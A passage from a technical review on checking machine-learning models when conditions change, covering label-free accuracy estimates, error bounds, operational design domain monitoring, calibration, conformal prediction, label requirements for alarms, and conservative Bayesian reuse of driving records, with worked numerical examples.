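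|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and similar | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Photographs collected again | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| iWildCam | Camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | Only the hardest subgroup | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 |
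| CheXpert | Only the hardest subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

On Camelyon17 and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, choosing the model with the best agreement score would tend to select one of the worst models. The comparison puts COTT at a disadvantage because COTT assumes that the mix of correct answers changes little, and the subgroup tests change it completely.

A misleading cue can cause this kind of reversal. The imaginary pedestrian detector adds up evidence from a human outline and a shadow on the ground. If parked cars hide some outlines by day, versions that give more weight to shadows will score better in daylight and worse at night, so the line slopes downwards. Two versions that both rely on shadows will also miss the same people at night, so their agreement can be mistaken for accuracy.

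Yu and colleagues suspect the same cause in CelebA, where the task is to tell whether a person in a photograph is blond. Most blond people in the training pictures are women, so models often label blond men as not blond, with high confidence. To test this explanation, they split a different dataset, with no strong misleading cue, into subgroups by category. The average correlation for five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79 in every subgroup, so small or unusual subgroups are not a problem in themselves.

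A high rank correlation doesn't mean that the estimates are accurate. A method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 20 points still ranks the models perfectly. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, therefore separate ranking many models on one dataset from estimating one model's accuracy on many datasets. An assessor who has to approve one fixed model needs the accuracy estimates, but ODP-Bench mainly measures ranking.

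Of the 29 datasets, 27 contain images to classify and two contain text. None involves an object detector like YOLO11m. These methods would need changes to work on detectors, because when a detector misses a pedestrian, there may be no box and therefore no confidence score. Predicting how often a language model will misbehave is also a different problem.

### An upper bound from a critic

Mishra and Liu (2025) observe in *ODD* that many of these estimates are good on average but too high under large shifts, when an assessor most needs them. For safety, an upper limit on the error would be more useful than a best guess.

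Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derived such a limit. A model's error rate is simply how often it disagrees with the correct answers. Its error rate in new conditions is therefore its old error rate plus the increase in that disagreement. Nobody can measure the increase without labels, so they replace it with the largest increase they can produce. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the original on old cases and disagree with it on new ones. Then

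new error ≤ old error + (disagreement with the critic on new cases − disagreement with the critic on old cases) + an allowance for sampling.

Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of old cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old cases and 27% of new ones. Adding the 25-point rise in disagreement to the old error rate gives 35%. With 10,000 cases of each kind and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error adds 2.7 points, so the bound is about 38%. Ben-David and colleagues' bound uses the worst pair of models in a whole class. This bound is usually much tighter because one model in the pair is always the one being assessed.

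The word "almost" in the title refers to an assumption that the correct answers don't disagree with the model more than the critic does. The usual argument is that training picks the critic to make the model look bad, whereas nobody picks the correct answers that way. The assumption fails for the town signs. The new pictures there are identical to the old ones, so no critic can disagree with the model more on the new ones, and the bound stays close to zero.

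Mishra and Liu found that the critic's training goals conflict when some new cases look like old ones. For a new picture that resembles the old data, one goal is to agree with the model and the other is to disagree. The critic can then disagree more than necessary, which makes the bound too pessimistic. Their method, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD, unrelated to operational design domains), trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier gives a new picture only a 20% chance of being new, disagreement on that picture gets a fifth of the full weight in training.

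They report tighter bounds that still nearly always held on several real datasets. These bounds require a further assumption that, where old and new cases overlap, the model is wrong no more often on the new ones. A change in the correct answers would therefore break the bound even within the overlap.

A smaller error bound is an improvement only if the critic still finds enough disagreement. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the usual way of training critics can fail to find the one that disagrees most, even with unlimited data. Standard training cannot directly maximise the number of disagreements, so researchers use a smoother substitute, and the critic that scores best on the substitute is not always the one that disagrees most. Both earlier methods have this flaw. Marchant and colleagues designed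 a substitute that found more disagreement in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. Many of the earlier bounds were therefore lower than they should have been, although that alone doesn't show that the true error exceeded them.

### A second opinion, or no new data at all

Models that share a misleading cue can agree on wrong answers, so it might help to compare a model with one that learned from very different data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on a huge variety of pictures and captions. The paper's method, FRAP, first rescales CLIP's confidence to match that of the model being assessed. It then averages the two models' predictions for each picture, giving more weight to the more confident one, and measures how well the assessed model's prediction fits the average. Like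 ATC, it sets a threshold on old data and counts the new cases that fall below it.

Across 18 test settings, FRAP's estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7 for COTT and about 8.5 for ATC. FRAP had the smallest error in 6 of the 18. It is doubtful how much CLIP's knowledge contributes, because replacing its predictions with random ones in a control experiment raised the average error only to 8.1 points, still slightly better than ATC. The result also depends on the reference model and its settings. With SigLIP, a similar model, in place of CLIP, the error was 7.3 points using FRAP's own rescaling and 5.7 using a fixed scale. Li and colleagues leave open how to choose a reference model.

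In their tests, which included copies of models saved at different stages of training, ATC was off by 12 to 13 points on natural variations of CIFAR-10. In Garg and colleagues' tests, it was off by about 3 points. An assessor therefore can't assume that a published error will apply to another model, even for a similar shift.

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, go further and use no data from the new conditions. They take pairs of chest X-rays from the same patient and pairs from different patients, and measure how much a model's predictions differ within each pair:

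STAMP = 1 − (average squared difference, same patient) / (average squared difference, different patients).

If the averages are 0.02 and 0.10, the score is 0.8. A high score means the model's predictions depend mostly on who the patient is and little on differences between scans of the same patient, such as the patient's position.

One study scored 44 models on X-rays from one source and compared the resulting ranking with the models' performance on four other collections. The rank correlation was about 0.85 on three of them but only 0.31 on the fourth, which covers a single disease. The average correlation was 0.715, compared with 0.38 for average thresholded confidence (ATC) and 0.32 for agreement, which both used the new X-rays. But ranking the models by their validation AUROC on the original X-rays did as well, with an average of 0.727.

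STAMP adds some information, since it still predicted performance on one of the new collections after Mahbub and Biswas controlled for AUROC and model size (correlation 0.54). On photographs, where they compared pairs from the same category, the rank correlation for 27 models was between 0.91 and 0.98 on five kinds of shift. But STAMP is calculated only from old data, so a model's score is the same wherever the model is used. The score may help a hospital choose between two models, but it cannot show whether that hospital's scanner will make both less accurate.

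### Ranking, alarms and safety claims

Accuracy estimates made without labels are easiest to justify for choosing among models, because only the order matters and confusing two close candidates does little harm. For degraded images, new backgrounds and repeated data collection, the better methods usually rank the models nearly correctly. The ranking may be reversed if the candidates rely on a misleading cue, so a buyer who suspects this needs labels to check it.

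An estimate can also warn that accuracy may have fallen. If it is normally within 5 points of the true accuracy and suddenly drops by 20, that is a good reason to label some recent cases and find out why. A steady estimate is much weaker evidence that accuracy has held up. ATC doesn't fall when the model is confident in its errors, agreement doesn't fall when models make the same errors, and neither changes if the correct answers change but the inputs don't.

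Safety claims need far more precision than these methods have. The smallest average error that Baek and colleagues reported for any dataset was 0.27 percentage points, or nearly 3 cases in 1,000. That would be excellent for a model with 80% accuracy, but if a model is claimed to fail in only 1 in 1,000 cases, the error is larger than the claimed failure rate. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound has the right form for a safety claim because it is an upper limit with a stated confidence. But reducing its sampling allowance to 0.1 points would take about 7.5 million labelled old cases and as many unlabelled new ones, and the claim would still rest on the assumption about the critic.

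A small number of labels can replace most of these assumptions. If an assessor picks 300 new cases at random, has experts label them correctly, and finds that the model is right on 75%, the margin of error is about 5 points, whatever kind of shift has occurred. That is similar to the typical error of the label-free methods on difficult datasets.

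## Can a system detect that it has left its envelope?

A truck that drives into a snowstorm needs a warning within seconds, which is too soon for a labelled sample to show that accuracy has fallen. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats departures from the operational design domain as inevitable on open roads. Its example is a self-driving truck that travels between freight depots. The truck has to measure its conditions correctly, detect that they are outside the permitted range, and reach a minimal risk condition, such as a standstill on the hard shoulder.

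If the truck fails to detect that it has left its envelope, it may keep driving. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a vehicle that can still drive outside its ODD but can no longer make a safe emergency stop. Nothing seems wrong until a part fails, and then stopping safely may depend on luck.

Engineers can monitor a system's inputs, the model's confidence in its answers, or its errors. Inputs and confidence are available immediately, but engineers can't measure errors until someone finds out the correct answers.

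### Rules for the operating conditions

The simplest check compares sensor readings with the written ODD. It might cover the vehicle's position and speed, the time of day and the amount of rain. Kläs and colleagues use satellite positioning for such a check in their stop-sign example.

A single limit causes trouble when conditions hover around it. If automated driving has to stop when visibility falls below 100 metres, drifting fog could switch it off and on several times a minute. Engineers often solve this with two limits, for example by switching off below 100 metres and back on only above 150.

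A harder problem arises when the written ODD does not match what the model has learned. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, and a check on the car's position would catch this. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that the model also covers some parts of the ODD badly, for instance where developers had trouble collecting data. If the ODD permits snow, checking conditions against it will not raise an alarm when YOLO11m misses most of the buses in snow. Better rules are difficult to write because, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes, people often use learned models where they cannot fully specify the conditions.

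### Distance from the training data

Chemists use models to predict properties such as toxicity from a compound's structure, and they call the region where they trust a model's predictions its applicability domain. OECD guidance requires a clearly defined domain for any model used in regulation. The crudest definition is a box that runs from the lowest to the highest training value of each input. A compound can fall inside the box and still be unusual, for example if it is both very small and very oily but none of the small training compounds were very oily.

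Leverage takes such combinations into account. For a compound with properties x and a table X of the training compounds' properties, it is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

The average leverage of the training compounds is p/n, where p is the number of coefficients in the model and n is the number of compounds. A common rule is to distrust predictions for compounds whose leverage is more than three times that average. With 5 coefficients and 100 compounds, the limit is 0.15. But leverage measures distance from the centre of the data, so it doesn't detect gaps in the middle.

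Measuring the distance to the nearest training example finds those gaps too. Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Model Agnostic Reliability Quantification of Machine Learning Models*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, use this distance to decide whether to accept a prediction. Their method, LADDR, calculates a "relative reliability" of

L = exp(−2D),

where D is the distance to the nearest training example, with a separate scale for each variable. The score is 1 at a training example and approaches 0 far away. It is not the probability that the prediction is right.

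Engineers set the scales by choosing an extrapolation diameter, the width around a training example within which the score stays above 0.2. If a training example has the value 0.5 and the diameter is 0.36, the score falls to 0.2 at 0.32 and 0.68. If the system accepts only scores of at least 0.5, it accepts values between about 0.42 and 0.58.

Chen and colleagues tested LADDR on simulations of an experimental nuclear reactor in which one of two coolant pumps slows down. A neural network predicted the peak temperature inside the fuel, which operators generally cannot measure, from the coolant's temperature and flow. A prediction within 10 °C counted as correct. The researchers deliberately made the network inaccurate so that LADDR would have errors to detect. The network was trained on scenarios in which the pump kept at least 51.6% of its normal speed.

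| Test scenarios | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump keeps at least 51.6% of its speed | 13,825 | 931 | 635 | 4,084 |
| Pump falls to 38.7% or less | 6,865 | 3,783 | 400 | 3,487 |

In the more severe scenarios, about 27% of all predictions were wrong, but only 5.5% of those LADDR accepted were. However, more than half of the predictions it rejected in these scenarios were right. It rejected 35.5% of the correct predictions, compared with 6.3% in the familiar scenarios. The network was right nearly as often in the severe scenarios (73%) as in the familiar ones (76%), so being far from the training data did not make a prediction wrong.

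LADDR also checks the network's output, because the fuel temperature it predicts is one of the variables LADDR compares. If the predicted temperature is unlike those in similar training examples, the score drops. The method works well with three variables, the most that Chen and colleagues had tried, but a colour picture has more than a million.

Detectors for images usually measure how far a network's internal features for a new image are from those for its training images, or use the network's uncertainty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither shows whether an image is out of distribution. A half-hidden truck can make a model uncertain even though such trucks are common in its training data. A tram can produce nearly the same features as a bus, even if the model never trained on trams. Larger models, more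 data and training on outliers did not solve the problem.

A learned detector also has its own envelope. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural detectors from its method because each would need separate training and assurance, and possibly another ODD.

### Changes that leave the inputs the same

The town signs look the same after the speed limit changes, so an alarm that uses only the pictures goes off exactly as often as before. The same is true of alarms that monitor the model's answers or confidence, because a fixed model calculates both from the pictures.

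No input check can detect pure concept drift, in which the correct answers change but the inputs do not. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that detectors that work without labels assume the two often change together. That is frequently reasonable, since a new hospital form, for example, may change both the data and what they mean. Detecting pure concept drift requires labels or outside information, such as a map update with a new speed limit.

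Input checks also raise alarms about harmless changes. YOLO11m scored as well in fog as on clear days, but a detector that looks for unfamiliar images might flag every foggy one. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) warns that drift detectors that work without labels are prone to false alarms even when nothing has really changed, because noise is hard to distinguish from a shift.

### Does confidence fall along with accuracy?

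A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its answers with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch by sorting answers into groups by confidence and calculating the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) · |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 400 answers with 70% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. A model with a low error may still not be useful. For example, a model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish the sick from the healthy.

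Temperature scaling corrects for overconfidence by dividing all the model's raw scores by one number, T, chosen on held-out data. If "truck" scores 3 and "bus" scores 1, the model's confidence in "truck" is 88%. With T = 2, it falls to 73%. Accuracy doesn't change because the order of the answers stays the same.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) showed in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that temperature scaling often fails on data that differs from the training data. They tested image classifiers on 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths, as well as models for text and ad clicks. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the shift grew, whichever method they used. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data and small shifts, but its calibration error rose considerably on larger ones. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, generally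 did best, and five networks provided most of the benefit.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent image model designs were underconfident on ordinary photographs from ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.094. The models' calibration improved on distorted photographs because their accuracy fell further than their confidence, which cancelled out some of the underconfidence.

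That improvement depends on not correcting the underconfidence. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary photographs to 0.016, but this kind of correction could worsen calibration under severe shift. For EVA, another of the new designs, scaling raised calibration error by 0.018 at the second-strongest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the strongest.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes in conditions, such as new scanners, hospitals and camera locations, because artificial distortions may not represent such changes well. Classifiers adapted from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration further. For single models, the best strategy was to include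 a few unrelated pictures of surface textures when recalibrating. Methods designed for shift were not necessarily better than simple ones. Improving calibration on shifted data also often worsened it on familiar data, so a developer who chooses the best-calibrated model on the usual test may reject one that would be better calibrated under shift.

However, pretraining does not always help. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) attached simple classifiers to 16 fixed image encoders, most of them pretrained, and tested them on satellite and aerial pictures. Under simulated cloud, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34 at medium severity and 0.15 at the highest, where cloud covered the whole picture. Nearly all the models became overconfident. Those pretrained on satellite and aerial pictures became more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs,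 although the two groups were equally well calibrated on clear pictures.

Completely overcast pictures may not contain enough information for a correct answer, but a calibrated model would then have low confidence. A system with such a model could hand its least confident answers to a person. Lehmann and colleagues found that this does not work when wrong answers come with high confidence. The gain in accuracy can also be small. Even if the system hands over 10% of its answers and all of them are wrong, accuracy on the rest rises only from 15% to about 17%.

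### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers, and guarantees how often it contains the true one. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction, which works with any model. To forecast temperatures with 90% coverage:

1. Collect n labelled cases that played no part in training.
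2. Run the model on them and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Give each new forecast as the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

With 99 cases, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 2.4 °C and the model predicts 20 °C, the interval runs from 17.6 to 22.4 °C.

The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors. Writing α for the permitted miss rate, here 0.1,

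P(the interval contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α.

The model can be arbitrarily bad, in which case the intervals are wide. But the argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, but a series that drifts over time is not.

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee applies only to coverage averaged over all cases. If 90% of cases occur by day and 10% at night, coverage of 95% by day and 45% at night averages 90%.

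### Weighting the old cases

Under covariate shift, an assessor can restore the guarantee by giving each old case a weight equal to

w(x) = (probability of input x in the new conditions) / (probability of x in the old ones).

If night pictures make up 10% of the old cases and 50% of the new ones, each night picture gets a weight of 5 and each day picture gets 0.56. The position in the ranking is then found by adding up weights instead of counting cases. Barber and colleagues credit this version to Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) and note that the ratio of new to old frequencies must be known or well approximated. As with reweighted failure probabilities, weighting cannot help with conditions missing from the old data.

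Barber and colleagues' own version works for any kind of change, including concept drift, but provides a weaker guarantee. The assessor fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each old case in advance, usually with less weight on older cases. Then

lost coverage ≤ Σ wᵢ · dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ measures how much swapping the new case with old case i changes the distribution of the data. It is the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the swap, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. If the distribution stays the same, dᵢ is 0. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions that the two cases come from.

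Suppose an assessor has one labelled case from each of the last 100 days, and d grows by 0.005 for each day of age. With equal weights, the bound on lost coverage is 25 percentage points, so a nominal 90% interval is guaranteed only 65% coverage. If each case's weight is 0.95 to the power of its age in days, the bound falls to about 9 points.

Forgetting faster would reduce the bound further, but it leaves too little data. With 0.85 in place of 0.95, the old cases have a total weight of less than 6. The new case has a weight of 1, or 15% of the total, and its error could be of any size. A 90% interval can leave out only 10% of the weight, so it has to be infinitely wide.

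On records of Australian electricity use, the standard method's coverage fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while the weighted version's stayed close to 90%. But nobody can calculate the bound for a real system without knowing the distances dᵢ, which depend on how fast the world has changed.

### Coverage on corrupted pictures

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use unlabelled new cases to choose the weights on the old cases. A classifier scores every possible label, and the correct label's score must be one of these, which limits how far the correct labels' scores can have moved. The method adjusts the weights to minimise an upper bound on the resulting loss of coverage.

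Several methods were tested on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption and a coverage target of 90%. For classification, a conformal method gives a set of possible categories instead of an interval. The table shows coverage, with the average number of categories in the set, out of 1,000, in brackets.

| Severity | Standard method | Estimated covariate-shift weights | Optimal-transport weights | Using labelled new cases |
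|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7% (2.7) | 84.0% (5.3) | 94.8% (29.4) | 89.8% (10.7) |
| 3 | 58.7% (3.3) | 71.7% (12.7) | 93.5% (123.3) | 89.9% (80.1) |
| 5 | 29.8% (3.3) | 48.2% (29.4) | 84.0% (265.5) | 89.7% (338.6) |

The standard method's sets hardly grew while their coverage fell from 79% to 30%, so a user who judged uncertainty by set size would have had no warning. The optimal-transport column shows whichever of two variants had better coverage. That variant recovered most of the lost coverage, but at the highest severity its sets contained over a quarter of all the categories. Even with labelled new cases, sets needed 339 categories to reach 90% coverage. A set that large is useless for naming an object, though it does show that the model cannot name it.

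Correia and Louizos advise checking for a shift before using their method, because it can make coverage worse when there is none.

### Adjusting the intervals over time

If correct answers keep arriving, the intervals can adapt. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the miss rate used to build each interval, αₜ, after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − missₜ).

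Here α is the target miss rate, missₜ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and each success raises αₜ by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one interval in ten misses.

The average miss rate approaches the target over time however the data change, even under concept drift. With these settings and a starting value of 0.1, the average miss rate over 10,000 cases is within 0.91 percentage points of 10%.

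A long-run average can hide failure in a short, dangerous period. Suppose a storm affects 10 cases in every 100, and the intervals miss all 10 and none of the other 90. The average miss rate is 10%. The update rule would not prevent this, because the storm lowers αₜ by 10 × 0.009 = 0.09 and the 90 calm cases raise it by 90 × 0.001 = 0.09, so the intervals are as narrow before the next storm as they were before the last one.

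A larger γ makes the intervals widen sooner but makes them less stable. No value of γ helps with the first case of a storm, or with any later case that comes before the first correct answer arrives.

### How many labelled cases does an alarm need?

Counting errors detects every kind of shift that affects accuracy, including pure concept drift. The difficulty is collecting enough labelled cases. Suppose an alarm should have a 5% chance of going off when the error rate is still p₀, and an 80% chance when it has risen to p₁. By a normal approximation, the number of cases it needs is

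n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

Detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% takes about 390 cases. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 8,000, and a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% takes about 80,000. In all three, the assessor expects about 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and the alarm goes off at 13. The rarer the errors, the more cases it takes to see 13 of them.

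Large jumps in the error rate are much easier to detect. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, an alarm that goes off at the second error in 300 cases has an 80% chance of catching the rise and a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

These figures are for a single test. If an assessor runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on new cases every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Stricter limits reduce that chance but require more cases.

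### Late and missing labels

A hospital that handles 50 patients a week and eventually learns the correct diagnosis for all of them would need about 8 weeks to collect enough cases to detect a rise in errors from 2% to 4%, and about three years to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. Delays in confirming diagnoses add to these times, and they ran to eight weeks for one of the systems that Kopanitsa studied. With an eight-week delay, the first alarm for the rise from 2% to 4% would come after 16 weeks. By then the system would have diagnosed 800 patients and made about 16 more errors than at the old rate.

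*STUDD* (2021) notes that labels sometimes never arrive, and *Time to Retrain?* says that labeling every case in a fast data stream is unrealistic. If staff label a random tenth of the cases, collecting the same number of labels takes ten times as long, but the estimate remains unbiased.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the system's answers determine which cases get labels. Suppose 200 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have a disease. A model flags 320 patients, and 160 of them have it. Doctors give a confirmatory test only to flagged patients, so they find that half the flags are right and never learn about the 40 patients the model missed.

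A year later, the model is run on another 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. It flags 200 patients, and 100 of them have it. Half the flags are still right, so the hospital's records show no decline. But the model now misses 100 of the 200 sick patients, up from 40. Collecting more labels for flagged patients would not reveal this.

To detect the change, the hospital has to test some of the patients the model did not flag. The disease rate among them has risen from 0.4% to 1.0%. By the same formula, detecting that rise takes a random sample of about 980 patients, nearly all of whom would be healthy.

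## How much of a safe operating record carries over to new conditions?

New labelled cases are slow to collect, but a system in service often has a long record of failures and failure-free use, called operational evidence. This record reflects the conditions in which it was collected, so when a fleet of driverless cars moves to a new city, or winter turns to summer, an assessor has to decide how well it still predicts the fleet's reliability.

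### Keep everything or start again

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, say that assessors usually either reuse the old record in full or discard it. The safety standards IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 allow "proven in use" arguments, which cite past service as evidence that a product is safe. US medical regulation similarly uses "substantial equivalence" to an existing product. Such rules aim to ensure that a change doesn't reduce safety, but they don't specify how much weight a judgement that the change is safe should have once new test results come in.

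Suppose a car has handled 1,000 scenarios in winter and 200 in summer without a failure. (A scenario is a short stretch of driving in which a traffic situation develops.) If the assessor counts all 1,200 as summer driving, the zero-failure rule of 3/n puts the summer failure probability below 1 in 400. If the assessor discards the winter record, the limit rises to 1 in 67. The 1 in 400 limit is too optimistic if summer is more dangerous for this car, but if it isn't, discarding the winter record wastes most of the evidence.

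### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible value of the failure probability, and updates it as test results arrive. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, so in conservative Bayesian inference they state only a few partial beliefs. The method then uses the lowest confidence given by any prior that fits those beliefs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, trace the idea to work by Bishop and others in 2011.

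In the simplest case, the assessor needs a failure probability of at most 0.001 and is 80% confident, before testing, that it is at most 0.0001. The least favourable prior puts the whole 80% at exactly 0.0001, because lower values would make a clean test more likely. It puts the other 20% just above 0.001, because a system that barely misses the requirement is the hardest bad system to expose. After n scenarios without failure,

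confidence = 0.8 · 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 · 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 · 0.999ⁿ).

After 200 scenarios the confidence is 82.7%, and it takes about 1,730 to reach 95%.

The result depends heavily on the choice of prior. An assessor with the same 80% belief could spread the other 20% evenly over all failure probabilities from 0.001 to 1. Most of those would lead to a failure almost immediately, so 200 clean scenarios would raise the confidence to 99.9%. The assessor's stated beliefs don't support that even spread, and the conservative method doesn't assume it.

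### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the method to a car that stays in the same city, with the same software, from one season to the next. Their assessor has three beliefs:

- 80% confidence that the failure probability in winter is at most 0.0001;
- 80% confidence that the failure probability in summer is at most 0.0001;
- 90% confidence that the failure probability in summer is no higher than in winter.

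The third belief is that summer will be no worse than winter. The assessor in the example expects this because difficult scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios to 200 clean summer ones raises the confidence that summer meets the 0.001 requirement from 0.844 to about 0.899. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

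These confidence figures are not the true worst case, because the stated beliefs also fit less favourable priors. Without a winter record, the simple formula above still applies and gives 0.827. With 1,000 winter scenarios, the least favourable prior divides the assessor's belief among four possibilities:

| Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer | Belief before testing | Belief after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios |
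|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 70% | 84.7% |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10% | 0% |
| Just above 0.001 | Just above 0.001 | 10% | 4.1% |
| 0 | Just above 0.001 | 10% | 11.2% |

The three beliefs don't rule out the second row, even though nobody expects a car to fail in every winter scenario and be safe in summer. An assessor who wants to rule it out has to state and justify a further belief.

On this calculation, the winter record raises confidence from 0.827 to 0.847, as much as about 160 more summer scenarios would. The published estimate is close, at 120. On either estimate, a winter scenario counts for between a tenth and a fifth as much as a summer one.

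### Why the gain levels off

Enough clean winter driving rules out the second and third rows of the table, in which the car is unsafe in winter. That leaves 70 points of belief on "safe in both" and 10 on "unsafe only in summer", so the probability that the car is safe in both seasons is 87.5%. The 200 summer scenarios raise it to about 89%. More winter driving cannot raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about whether the car is less safe in summer.

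Even this limit depends on an extra assumption, that the failure probability in winter is at least 0.0001. Without it, the worst-case confidence peaks at about 0.858 after some 2,200 winter scenarios, then falls to 0.755 after 10,000. It falls because, in the least favourable prior, the car that never fails in winter is the one that is unsafe in summer, and a longer record without failures makes that car more likely. It is certain to complete 10,000 winter scenarios without failure, while a car with a failure probability of 0.0001 has only a 37% chance of doing so.

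The result is very sensitive to the assessor's confidence that summer is no worse:

| Confidence that summer is no worse | Worst-case confidence in the 0.001 requirement |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.922 |
| 95% | 0.885 |
| 90% | 0.847 |
| 80% | 0.765 |

Complete confidence that the new conditions are no worse gives the same answer as counting all 1,200 scenarios as summer driving, so anyone who reuses a record in full is implicitly assuming that certainty. If confidence is below about 87.5%, including the winter record makes the worst case lower than the 0.827 that the summer scenarios support alone.

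### Is summer really no worse?

If difficult scenarios drop from 14% of all scenarios in winter to 9% in summer, the assessor has good reason to expect fewer failures of the kinds they know about. Suppose the car fails in 50 of every 100,000 difficult scenarios and 2 of every 100,000 ordinary ones. Overall, it then fails in about 9 of every 100,000 scenarios in winter and 6 of every 100,000 in summer.

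Suppose road crews work mostly in summer, so that 1% of summer scenarios involve roadworks, and the car fails in 1 in 100 of those. Roadworks alone then add 0.0001 to the summer failure rate, which makes summer nearly twice as dangerous as winter. The weather statistics are still correct, but the assessor did not list roadworks. Comparing known hazards can therefore support some confidence that the new conditions are no worse, but no calculation turns 14% and 9% into a confidence of 90%. The 90% is a judgement, and the table above shows how much depends on it.

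The example also assumes that the car itself doesn't change. Driverless cars often get software updates, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave those to future work.

### When clean runs prove less than they seem to

So far, each scenario has counted as an independent test. Real failures often cluster, because a storm or an unusual road can cause one mistake after another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* uses a model with two numbers, the overall failure probability p and the probability r that one failure is followed by another. The chance of n successes in a row is

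(1 − p) · [1 − (1 − r)p / (1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If r equals p, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. A car that fails in 1 scenario in 100 then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 scenarios without a failure. If r is 0.99, so that failures come in runs of about 100, the chance is 89%. In that case a clean test is weak evidence of reliability, because it probably fell between two runs of failures.

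Salako and Zhao found that if the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, more failure-free tests eventually lower the worst-case confidence. In a simplified example, an assessor gives an 80% chance that the system's failure probability is 0.0001 and a 19% chance that it is just above 0.001, with independent failures in both cases. The remaining 1% is the chance that the failure probability is just above 0.001 but the failures all occur together, so the system either passes every test or fails every test.

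| Scenarios without failure | Confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
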